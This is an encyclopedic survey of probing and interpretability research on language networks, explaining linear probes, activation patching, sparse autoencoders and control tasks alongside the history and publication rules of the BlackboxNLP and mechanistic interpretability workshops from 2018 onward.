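# Probing research at BlackboxNLP and the mechanistic interpretability workshops, 2018 to 2026

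## Probes, interventions and the two workshop series

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test what information those activations contain. Probing is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of this work concerns language. For example, a researcher may test whether a translation network's activations indicate which noun is the subject of a sentence. Researchers in this area have met every year since 2018 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on neural networks for natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computer science that deals with human language). A second series, the mechanistic interpretability workshops, began in 2024 and focuses on reverse engineering a network's computations.

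### Activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one such list for every token at every layer. An activation is one of these lists, or vectors, computed at a given layer and position for a given input. In a large language model, each activation has thousands of unlabeled entries.

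To build a probe, a researcher picks a property with known answers, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She runs many sentences through the network, records the activation h at one layer and position for each, and pairs it with the right answer. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, then computes

softmax(Wh + b).

If h has d entries and the property has k possible answers, W is a grid of numbers with k rows and d columns, and b is a list of k constants. Wh + b is a list of k scores, one per answer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts W and b so that the right answers receive high probabilities, usually by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the right answer.

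The network's weights stay fixed throughout, because otherwise a high score might reflect something the network learned during the test. Finally, the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on sentences not used to train it. Many papers call the probe a diagnostic classifier.

For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, a linear probe is a flat boundary between them in the space of activations. Some researchers instead use a small multi-layer network, which allows a curved boundary. Such a probe can detect more, but it is harder to tell how much of the answer was in the activation and how much the probe computed.

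### Present and used: a toy network

A toy network has an activation with only two entries, h = (h₁, h₂). h₁ is +1 when the subject of the input sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular. h₂ is +1 when the sentence is in the past tense and −1 when it is in the present. The network outputs the sign of h₂, so it sorts sentences by tense.

A linear probe can read number (singular or plural) from this activation without error. Let the row of W for "plural" be (2, 0), the row for "singular" be (−2, 0), and b be zero. A plural subject then produces the scores 2 and −2, and softmax gives "plural" a probability of e²/(e² + e⁻²), or about 0.98. A singular subject swaps the two scores, so "singular" gets the same probability. Tense makes no difference because both rows multiply h₂ by zero.

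Flipping h₁ alone turns (+1, +1) into (−1, +1). The probe's prediction changes from "plural" to "singular", but the network's output stays the same because it depends only on h₂. The same holds for all four activations the network can produce, whereas flipping h₂ always changes the output. The activation therefore contains information about number that the network does not use to produce its output.

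"Dogs" and "dog" are different inputs, and the difference can survive through many layers just because no layer has removed it. Even a perfect probe is therefore evidence only of what an activation contains, and showing how the network uses that information requires other evidence.

A linear probe can also fail when the information is present. Suppose the property of interest is whether h₁ and h₂ have the same sign. This can be computed from h, but no straight line separates (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) from (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly. Its low accuracy is evidence only against a linear encoding.

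### Interventions, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Flipping h₁ was an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation made to see whether the network's output changes. In a real network, an arbitrary change can create an activation that no actual input would produce, and the resulting output may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. Activation patching reduces this problem by taking the new value from another run of the same network. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and stores the activations from each, then runs the first input again while replacing a chosen activation, or part of one, with its counterpart from the second run.

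Suppose the toy network's first input is a past-tense sentence with a plural subject, represented as (+1, +1), and its second is a present-tense sentence with a singular subject, represented as (−1, −1). Copying h₁ from the second vector to the first gives (−1, +1), and the output remains "past". Copying h₂ instead gives (+1, −1), and the output becomes "present". Copying the whole vector also changes the output to "present", but the researcher could not tell from that result alone which entry mattered.

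The interchange intervention is a stricter variant of patching. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the task, then checks whether each swap changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm's causal variables are the quantities in it that should correspond to parts of the activation. For the toy network, the algorithm would be "find the tense and report it". Tense would be the only causal variable, and h₂ would be the part of the activation that corresponds to it.

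An intervention can also mislead when it has no effect. If three entries all recorded the tense and the output followed the majority, flipping any one of them would not change the output, even though the network depends completely on tense.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) described its field as reverse engineering a network's algorithms into mechanisms people can understand, often through circuits. In the toy network, the circuit for the output consists of h₂ and its connection to the output. A researcher can test the claim by setting everything outside the circuit to a neutral value, here h₁ = 0, and comparing the output with that of the full network. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two match. Here they agree on all four activations.

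Real activations rarely have one entry per property. The organisers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop noted that networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it means that single entries may have no clear meaning. One response is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation h as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. A common form computes feature strengths f = ReLU(Eh + c), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the activation as Df + a. The columns of D are the dictionary. Training adjusts E, c, D and a to keep the rebuilt activation close to h while penalising the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero.

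The vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) would be a sufficient dictionary for the toy network, because each activation is the sum of two of them. For example, a plural subject in the present tense has the activation (+1, −1), which is (1, 0) plus (0, −1). A probe starts from a property the researcher has chosen, while an SAE produces features that someone must interpret afterwards. Like the probe, the SAE's "plural" feature shows only that the activation distinguishes plural from singular. The researcher still has to intervene to learn whether the output depends on that distinction.

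### The two series and their rules of publication

Academic workshops are small meetings, often a day long, held alongside a large conference. BlackboxNLP has nearly always been held at EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), and once at the annual meeting of the ACL (Association for Computational Linguistics). The mechanistic interpretability workshops have been held at the machine learning conferences ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems).

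Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Tal Linzen organised the first BlackboxNLP. Two of them studied human language and cognition as well as machines, and in the workshop's announcement (BlackboxNLP, 2018) the organisers invited researchers to draw on psychology, linguistics and neuroscience along with machine learning. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) lists approaches presented at the workshop, including tests of whether interpretable knowledge can be decoded from a network's intermediate representations, which is what a probe does.

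The first organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop, by contrast, saw separate threads of work in industry and academia, each with its own notation and terms, and wanted to bring them together. The two series do overlap, though. Sarah Wiegreffe, for instance, helped to organise BlackboxNLP in 2022 and is listed in the schedule of NeurIPS (2025) as an organiser of that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop.

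The two workshop series differ most clearly in what happens to a paper after the workshop. An archival paper appears in formal proceedings and counts as published, while a non-archival paper is presented at the workshop and can still be published elsewhere. BlackboxNLP accepts both. Under its *Call for Papers* (2025), archival papers run to eight pages, report completed and unpublished research, and go through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identity. Accepted papers then enter the ACL Anthology, the association's public archive, which also holds the proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2024) and earlier editions. The non-archival extended abstracts run to two pages, may describe unfinished work or work from another venue, and do not need to pass double-blind review. These terms have changed little since 2018.

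The 2024 ICML workshop was also non-archival, but its review was stricter. It reviewed papers of up to eight pages double-blind and turned away work that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. The organisers later relaxed this rule, and in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) they welcomed papers already accepted to ICML's main conference.

BlackboxNLP's archival track has had the opposite effect, because authors can formally publish a paper only once. BlackboxNLP (2019) let authors submit the same paper to other venues. BlackboxNLP (2020) and BlackboxNLP (2021) told authors to withdraw a paper if EMNLP's main conference accepted it, so in those years, at least, the proceedings lost the papers that had most impressed EMNLP's reviewers. BlackboxNLP (2022) did not allow dual submission to the archival track. BlackboxNLP (2023) allowed it again, and BlackboxNLP (2025)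 allowed it with venues other than EMNLP.

| Year | Series | Edition | Host | Place | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BlackboxNLP | 1st | EMNLP | Brussels | Archival papers, non-archival abstracts |
| 2019 | BlackboxNLP | 2nd | ACL | Florence | Archival papers, non-archival abstracts |
| 2020 | BlackboxNLP | 3rd | EMNLP | Online | Archival papers, non-archival abstracts |
| 2021 | BlackboxNLP | 4th | EMNLP | Punta Cana and online | Archival papers, non-archival abstracts |
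| 2022 | BlackboxNLP | 5th | EMNLP | Abu Dhabi and online | Archival papers, non-archival abstracts |
| 2023 | BlackboxNLP | 6th | EMNLP | Singapore | Archival papers, non-archival abstracts |
| 2024 | BlackboxNLP | 7th | EMNLP | Miami | Archival papers, non-archival abstracts |
| 2024 | ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | 1st | ICML | Vienna | Non-archival |
| 2025 | BlackboxNLP | 8th | EMNLP | Suzhou | Archival papers, non-archival abstracts |
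| 2025 | Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | 2nd | NeurIPS | San Diego | Open to papers under review at NeurIPS |
| 2026 | Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | 3rd | ICML | Seoul | Non-archival |
| 2026 | BlackboxNLP | 9th | EMNLP | Budapest | Archival track |

The meeting in the last row, BlackboxNLP (2026), is scheduled for 28 October. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS invited papers still under review at the main conference. This is consistent with the workshop being non-archival but does not prove it, since BlackboxNLP has at times accepted dual submissions for its archival track.

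### Calls, review rules and prizes as evidence

A call for papers records what the organisers hoped to receive. Review rules list what reviewers should look for, and prizes are given to a few of the accepted papers. These records show what a group of specialists was prepared to accept as good work in a given year, and a series of them can show how their standards changed. They don't establish whether a method works.

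The wording of a call for papers is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an item can stay on the list of topics simply because nobody removed it, and a change may reflect little more than a rewrite. The list in ACL's *BlackboxNLP 2024* (2024) includes the question "how do we know that the analysis is valid?" A year later the corresponding question was how we know that an explanation is faithful to the model. This change may not reflect a new standard. The 2024 call gives its deadlines and the date of the workshop as 2023, which suggests that the organisers had adapted an older text. Its description of probing also closely matches the one in the report on the 2018 workshop.

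Review criteria tend to be general. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop judged submissions on originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance to its topics. Reviewers had to decide for themselves whether technical strength required an intervention or just an accurate probe. They did not have to read appendices, where authors often put additional checks.

BlackboxNLP also used some reviews from outside the workshop. In 2020 and 2021 it considered the main conference's reviews of dual submissions. According to the preface to its 2021 proceedings, it also accepted two papers that year through ACL Rolling Review, a shared system in which authors obtain reviews first and choose a venue later. The mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS sought reviewers among people who had written papers in the field, so its decisions reflect the standards of insiders more than those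 of machine learning at large.

A prize is a clearer signal, because judges have to rank papers that all met the standard for acceptance. The 2024 workshop at ICML paid $1,000, $500 and $250 to its top three papers. But judges can choose only among submitted papers, and they don't always publish their reasons. BlackboxNLP's announcement of its 2021 best paper gives only the title and authors. The winner, *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* by Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich, was about evaluating models, not probing, so the award doesn't show what the judges thought of probes.

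The NeurIPS (2025) call for workshop proposals described workshops as an informal venue for discussing work in progress. A workshop may accept a paper because it will start a useful argument, even if the reviewers don't believe its conclusion. The lists of accepted papers don't show which papers were accepted for this reason, and they omit the rejected submissions that would show what standard reviewers applied.

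## 2018: diagnostic classifiers at the first BlackboxNLP

### Probing before the workshop

Researchers were already training probes on language networks before the first BlackboxNLP. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained probes on sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole sentences. The probes were trained to predict a sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. Some of the embeddings came from an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates its activations at each step. Others were the average of the sentence's word vectors, so they did not depend on word order.

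Even so, a probe using the average was right 70% of the time about which of two words came first, compared with 50% for guessing. Adi and colleagues suggested that the probe was exploiting the tendency of some English words to come before others. Probes also predicted sentence length from the averages much better than chance. The reason seems to be that the entries of word vectors are scattered around zero and partly cancel out in a long average, so longer sentences tend to have embeddings closer to zero. In both cases, the accuracy was hard to interpret until the researchers asked how the probe might have reached its answers.

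In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, such as (8 − (2 + 3)). They hypothesised several procedures a network might follow and derived what its activations should contain after each symbol under each one. They then trained diagnostic classifiers to test those predictions.

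Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, made probing more like a standard test. They published ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, on properties ranging from sentence length to the tense of the main verb. They took a tense probe's success to mean that the network stored readable information about tense. They tried to rule out easier explanations, for instance by ensuring that no main verb in the tense task appeared in both the training and the test sentences. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could do well without any information about which verb was the main one.

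### The first workshop

Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen founded BlackboxNLP because neural networks had made language technology more accurate but harder for researchers to understand. In their report on the workshop, they counted 75 submissions and more than 600 EMNLP attendees who signed up. In the introduction to the proceedings (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018, *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*), they gave the number of submissions as 76, more than they had expected. The programme had three invited talks, eight shorter talks and 47 posters.

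Alishahi and colleagues identified four main themes. Some researchers changed a network's input and measured the effect on its performance, often with specially built datasets. Others tried to decode interpretable information from activations, usually with diagnostic classifiers. Others redesigned networks to make their internal states or outputs easier to explain. A fourth group studied how networks handled simplified or formal languages, such as strings of matching brackets.

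Some of the work on decoding dealt with weaknesses in earlier tests. According to Alishahi and colleagues, Geoff Bacon and Terry Regier tested tense probes on sentences whose verbs differ in tense, such as "we know who won", where the main verb is in the present and the other is in the past. On these sentences, a probe can't succeed just by detecting the most common tense. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez trained separate networks to tag words, rather than training a probe on the language model, and measured how closely the taggers' activations correlated with the language model's. They found that the language model acquired information about parts of speech before information about topics.

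### How an LSTM keeps track of number

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) won the best paper award. Three of its five authors were students at the University of Amsterdam. The other two, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema, had worked on the arithmetic study.

They studied subject-verb agreement. In English, a present-tense verb must match its subject in number, so "the dog chases the cat" is grammatical and "the dog chase the cat" is not. In "the dog near the parked cars barks", "cars" is an attractor, a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. A network that relied on the nearest noun would choose "bark", so researchers use agreement to test whether a network tracks sentence structure.

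The network was an LSTM that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained as a language model, to predict the next word. It had two layers of 650 units. At each word t, an LSTM layer computes

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The memory cell c carries information along the sentence, and g_t is new content that the layer computes from its current input and its previous hidden activation h_{t−1}. The entries of the forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o lie between 0 and 1. They control how much of the old memory the layer keeps, how much new content it adds, and how much of the memory appears in the hidden activation h.

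The test set had 41 original sentences, each with at least three words between subject and verb, and nine nonsense variants of each. The variants replaced words with random words of the same grammatical type, so that the network could not rely on which nouns and verbs usually go together. Giulianelli and colleagues counted the network as correct if it gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. It was correct on 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones. Gulordava and colleagues had reported 81.0% and 74.1% for the same model, and Giulianelli's group could not explain the difference.

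To find out where the network stored grammatical number, the group ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. They recorded c, h and the three gates in both layers at every word, and labelled each activation singular or plural to match the sentence's main verb. They trained a separate probe for each of the ten components. They tested the probes on new sentences, split by whether the network had favoured the right or the wrong verb. Averaged over all positions in the sentence, the probes had the following accuracies, where guessing would give 50%.

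| Component | Layer 1, right verb | Layer 1, wrong verb | Layer 2, right verb | Layer 2, wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation h | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
| Memory cell c | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
| Forget gate f | 69% | 55% | 86% | 61% |
| Input gate i | 68% | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| Output gate o | 69% | 56% | 87% | 60% |

Probes on the second layer did better than those on the first, and within each layer, probes on the memory cell and hidden activation did better than those on the gates. The probes were much less accurate on sentences where the network gave the wrong verb a higher probability. This suggests that many of the network's errors came from encoding the subject's number poorly, not just from failing to use it.

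Ravfogel, Goldberg and Tyers (2018) found a different pattern in Basque. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, presented at the same workshop, they trained an LSTM to recover missing suffixes and found that its activations largely contained the information it needed, even when it predicted the wrong suffix. However, their probes had two hidden layers, so the probes may have computed some of this information instead of extracting it from the activations.

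The English probes were most accurate at or just after the subject and at the verb, and less accurate in between. But the network usually gave the correct verb a higher probability, so it must have represented the subject's number in between in some way. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that this representation changed between the subject and the verb, so they trained a separate probe for each position and tested every probe at every position. They took this technique from neuroscience. Alishahi and colleagues had asked for this kind of borrowing in their call for papers.

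For this test they used sentences with an attractor three words after the subject and the verb six words after it. Probes trained at the subject did badly at other positions, but probes trained at any of the five positions between the subject and the verb worked about equally well at the other four. The group concluded that the LSTM first represents number in a short-lived form at the subject, then in a more stable form that lasts until just before the verb. A researcher who trained a probe only at the subject might have thought the information disappeared soon afterwards.

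The same test showed that, in sentences where the network favoured the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the following word, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below 50%. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the activations no longer contained any information about number. But a probe that is consistently wrong about a two-way choice must be detecting something, probably the number of the attractor, which would also explain why the network favoured the wrong verb.

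### Changing the network's activations with a probe

These results were evidence of what the activations contained. To test whether the network used that information, Giulianelli and colleagues used their probes to change the activations. They trained four probes, one for the hidden activation and one for the memory cell in each of the two layers. They ran the network on a sentence through the subject and measured each probe's error in predicting the correct grammatical number. Then they moved the activations slightly in the direction that reduced this error and ran the network on the rest of the sentence as usual.

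They described the update in words, as a use of the delta rule with a step size η of 0.5. In symbols, it is

h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h,

where L is the probe's loss, and the memory cell c changes in the same way. This reverses the training of a probe: the probe's weights stay fixed and the activation changes.

The formula is simpler for a linear probe with two answers. Let w be the row of W for "plural" minus the row for "singular", and let p be the probability that the probe assigns to "plural". Let y be 1 if the right answer is plural and 0 if it is singular. With the usual logarithmic loss, the update becomes

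h′ = h + η(y − p)w.

The activation therefore moves along the direction that the probe uses to tell plural from singular, and it moves further when the probe's error is larger. If the subject is plural and p is 0.27, the step is 0.5 × 0.73 × w, or 0.365w. If p is 0.95, the step is only 0.025w.

Doing this to the toy network from the previous section, using its number probe, would change only h₁ and leave the output the same. The LSTM's output did change, and its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones.

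One of the test sentences began "An official estimate issued in 2003". Before the intervention, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". Afterwards, it gave "suggests" about twice the probability of "suggest", assuming that the published scores are natural logarithms of probabilities. The scores for "in" and "2003" hardly changed, so the intervention had not disrupted the network's other predictions. Its effect on number also lasted, as probes remained more accurate later in the sentence, even on the gates, which the researchers had not changed directly.

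Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the probes had found features that the LSTM used. The experiment is better evidence for this than any probe accuracy could be, but it was small. The percentages correspond to 32 of the 41 original sentences correct before the intervention and 35 after it, and to 261 and 279 of the 369 nonsense sentences. The result for the nonsense sentences is more convincing, although they are all variants of the original 41.

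The researchers also needed the correct number for every sentence to calculate the update, so the higher accuracy is evidence about how the network works, not a practical way to improve it on new text. They compared the modified network only with the unmodified one. Moving the activations equally far in a random direction would have shown whether the probe's direction mattered.

The first BlackboxNLP prize went to a probing paper that included an intervention, although researchers developed more systematic intervention methods only from 2020 onwards. Alishahi and colleagues called the paper "especially illustrative" of the workshop's focus. They described both the decoding and the intervention but did not say how much each counted towards the award.

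### Probes on an untrained network

Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman checked their probes by running them on an untrained LSTM. They presented the work at BlackboxNLP as an extended abstract and gave the details in a longer paper, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018).

Their main question was which training task teaches a network the most about syntax. Earlier studies had compared networks trained on different data, so it was unclear whether the task or the data explained the results. Zhang and Bowman used text from the same collection throughout and compared four tasks:

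- language modelling, in which the network predicts the next word (their main version combined one network that read forwards with another that read backwards);
- translation from English to German;
- skip-thought, in which the network reads a sentence and predicts a neighbouring one;
- autoencoding, in which the network reproduces the sentence it has just read.

They trained the networks on between 1 million and 63 million sentences, though they had only 5 million for translation.

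The probes then predicted two kinds of tag for each word. The 45 part-of-speech tags mark categories such as noun and verb. The 1,327 tags from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which describes how words combine into phrases, give much more detail about a word's role in the sentence. For example, a transitive verb has the tag (S\NP)/NP, which means that it forms a sentence (S) by combining with a noun phrase (NP) on its right and then another on its left.

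Each probe was a small network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on all, 10% or 1% of the training sentences, which were tagged sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. As a baseline, they gave each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data. The table shows their results for the better of the two layers in each network trained on 5 million sentences and in the untrained LSTM.

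| Tags | Probe's training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Translation | Two-way language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
| CCG | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| CCG | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| CCG | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 81.2% | 83.0% |

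Language modelling scored highest in every row. With all of the tagged sentences, its lead over translation was less than one percentage point, but a two-way language model trained on 1 million sentences still beat a translation model trained on 5 million. Zhang and Bowman noted a possible reason that has little to do with syntax, which is that a language model learns by making a prediction at every word, as the tagging tasks also require.

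The untrained LSTM's weights were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, yet its CCG accuracy was almost 14 points above the baseline when the probe was trained on all of the tagged sentences. It also beat a forward-only language model trained on 63 million sentences, which reached 84.9%. The untrained LSTM had an advantage because it read in both directions, while the language model could not see the words that came next. Still, treating probe accuracy as a measure of what a network had learned would imply that the untrained LSTM had learned more about syntax than the trained language model.

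Zhang and Bowman thought the explanation was word identity. A network with random weights still mixes information about neighbouring words into each activation, and different words produce different activations. A large probe trained on plenty of tagged examples could learn to recognise particular combinations of words and memorise their tags. The activations would then give the probe little more than the identities of nearby words.

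A probe that memorises combinations has to be trained on many of them, and the results with less data fit this explanation. With 1% of the tagged sentences, the untrained LSTM fell below the baseline at part-of-speech tagging, and its gap to the language model grew from 2.8 points to 19.5. With all of the tagged sentences, the untrained LSTM did better than the autoencoder trained on 5 million sentences at both kinds of tagging, but it did worse at both with 1%.

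Zhang and Bowman also tested the explanation by training probes to take the activation at one word and identify another word a fixed distance away. In "I love NLP", a probe might have to recover "I" from the activation at "NLP". Probes did better on this task with the untrained LSTM than with any trained network, even though the trained networks gave higher tagging accuracy. They concluded that the trained networks had learned something about syntax beyond the identities of the words.

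This argument is good but indirect, because it shows that word identities were available in the untrained network, not that the tagging probe used them. Part of the gap with less data also comes from the word vectors, before the LSTM processes the sentence. With 1% of the tagged sentences, a probe on the language model's word vectors alone reached 89.1% on parts of speech, while one on random word vectors reached about 79%. This difference of about 10 points is roughly half of the 19.5-point gap. For CCG tags, word vectors explain a smaller share, about 8 of the 21 points, so more of that gap may reflect the trained LSTM's use of context.

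Zhang and Bowman also found that the first layer of their untrained LSTM was better than the second for predicting parts of speech, with accuracies of about 94% and 90%. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in a trained translation network. Because the architecture alone could produce this pattern, it doesn't show that training sorted simpler information into the lower layer.

Conneau and colleagues had already included untrained networks in their comparison, but with pretrained word vectors. Zhang and Bowman also randomized the word vectors in their untrained LSTM. Their baseline still couldn't separate what a random network preserves from what the probe learns by itself, a problem that control tasks addressed the following year.

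### What the organisers concluded

The workshop's organisers, Alishahi and colleagues, published their report in a journal in July 2019. They described how researchers usually infer what activations encode from a probe's high accuracy, but Zhang and Bowman's results led them to add a warning. A successful probe did not automatically prove that a network had learned to encode syntax, because "the diagnostic classifier itself" might be doing the learning. They did not propose a check that every probing study should include, or ask for interventions.

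Alishahi and colleagues saw no consensus on how to evaluate analysis methods. Some submissions had only checked whether their results matched existing intuitions, which they considered a useful first step, but they wanted more rigorous quantitative tests. They were also wary of asking people to rate explanations of a network's decisions, because an explanation can seem reasonable without describing what caused the decision. For future workshops, they wanted more neuroscientists to take part. They also called for standard datasets, like those that already existed for grammatical agreement, and for shared tasks, in which different groups work on the same problem.

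## 2019–2021: what a probe's accuracy can prove

### BERT at the 2019 workshop

By August 2019, when the second BlackboxNLP met in Florence, many researchers had turned from LSTMs to BERT, a language model that Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google had released the previous autumn. The bibliography site researchr lists 28 papers in the workshop's proceedings. Two have BERT in the title, and two more study attention in other Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

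Unlike in an LSTM, each token's activation in BERT can draw directly on the activations of all the other tokens, through components known as attention heads. A head computes three vectors from each token's activation: a query q, a key k and a value v. It combines them as follows:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The attention weight α_ij is the share that token j contributes to the head's output o_i for token i. The weights for each i add up to 1, so a head can pick out one token by giving it nearly all the weight.

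Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 attention heads in a 12-layer version of BERT, using 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Four heads gave more than half of their attention, on average, to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the separator, a marker at the end of each stretch of text. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. If so, changing that attention should make little difference to BERT's predictions, and they estimated that the effect was very small from layer 5 onwards.

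Clark and colleagues then tested the heads on grammatical relations. In the grammar they used, each word depends on a parent. In "the dog chased the cat", "cat" is the direct object of its parent, "chased". They treated each head as a ready-made classifier, taking the other word that received the most weight from a given word as the prediction for that word's parent or, in the other direction, its dependent. As a baseline, they always picked the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that worked best for each relation.

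| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner of a noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object of a verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject of a verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

BERT learned to fill in missing words and recognise consecutive passages without any grammatical labels, so the results for determiners and direct objects are striking. They also avoid the problem found with the untrained LSTM the year before, because a head that isn't trained as a probe can't learn the task from a probe's training data. Chance may explain some of the best heads' lead, since each was picked from 144, but it could hardly explain a lead of 47 points on direct objects. For other relations the best head barely beat the baseline, and Clark and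 colleagues did not claim that individual heads captured sentence structure as a whole.

To measure what the heads captured together, they did train a probe. It computed

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σ_k (w_k α^k_ij + u_k α^k_ji)),

where p(i | j) is the probability that word i is the parent of word j, and α^k_ij is the attention weight from word i to word j in head k. The probe learned only w_k and u_k, two numbers for each head. It found the right parent for 61% of words. A second version let those numbers depend on the two words, using ready-made word vectors, and reached 77%.

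They compared the second version with three baselines. Always choosing the word to the right gave 26%, and running the same probe on a BERT with random weights above its word vectors gave 30%. A small network that received only the word vectors and the distance between the words reached 58%, 19 points below the probe on BERT's attention.

Two attendees reported that Clark and colleagues won the best paper award at BlackboxNLP 2019 (Vinit and Daniel (2019), in *ACL 2019 Thoughts and Notes*), though the workshop's programme doesn't name a winner. The previous year's winners had changed a network's activations to see whether its output changed, but Clark and colleagues did not intervene on BERT. They knew that other researchers had altered attention weights in other networks without changing the predictions. They answered that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, and that a head that tracked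 a grammatical relation was an important finding even if the network didn't always use it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The dispute over trained probes took place mostly in main-conference papers, but it gave the workshop's reviewers specific checks to ask for. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the first of these checks at EMNLP in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They kept the trained network and replaced the labels, whereas Zhang and Bowman had replaced the network with a random one.

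The control task for part-of-speech tagging gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so if "dog" drew the tag for prepositions, it always counted as a preposition. No network could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so a probe could do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

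They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers that reads text in both directions. Each ELMo activation vector has 1,024 entries, so a linear probe for 45 tags has 45 × 1,024 weights and 45 constants, or 46,125 parameters. A multilayer probe computes softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)), leaving out the constants. With 1,000 hidden units, it has about 1.07 million parameters, about 23 times as many as the linear probe.

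| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the multilayer probe is 21.6 points more accurate on the random tags. Because it can memorise so well, its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably make multilayer probes more selective.

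Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. Several earlier studies had found that probes tagged parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe also did (97.2% against 96.6%). But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that word identity was easier to recover from the first layer, which would help a probe with both real and random tags. A probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, close to the second layer's accuracy, but its selectivity was 20.6.

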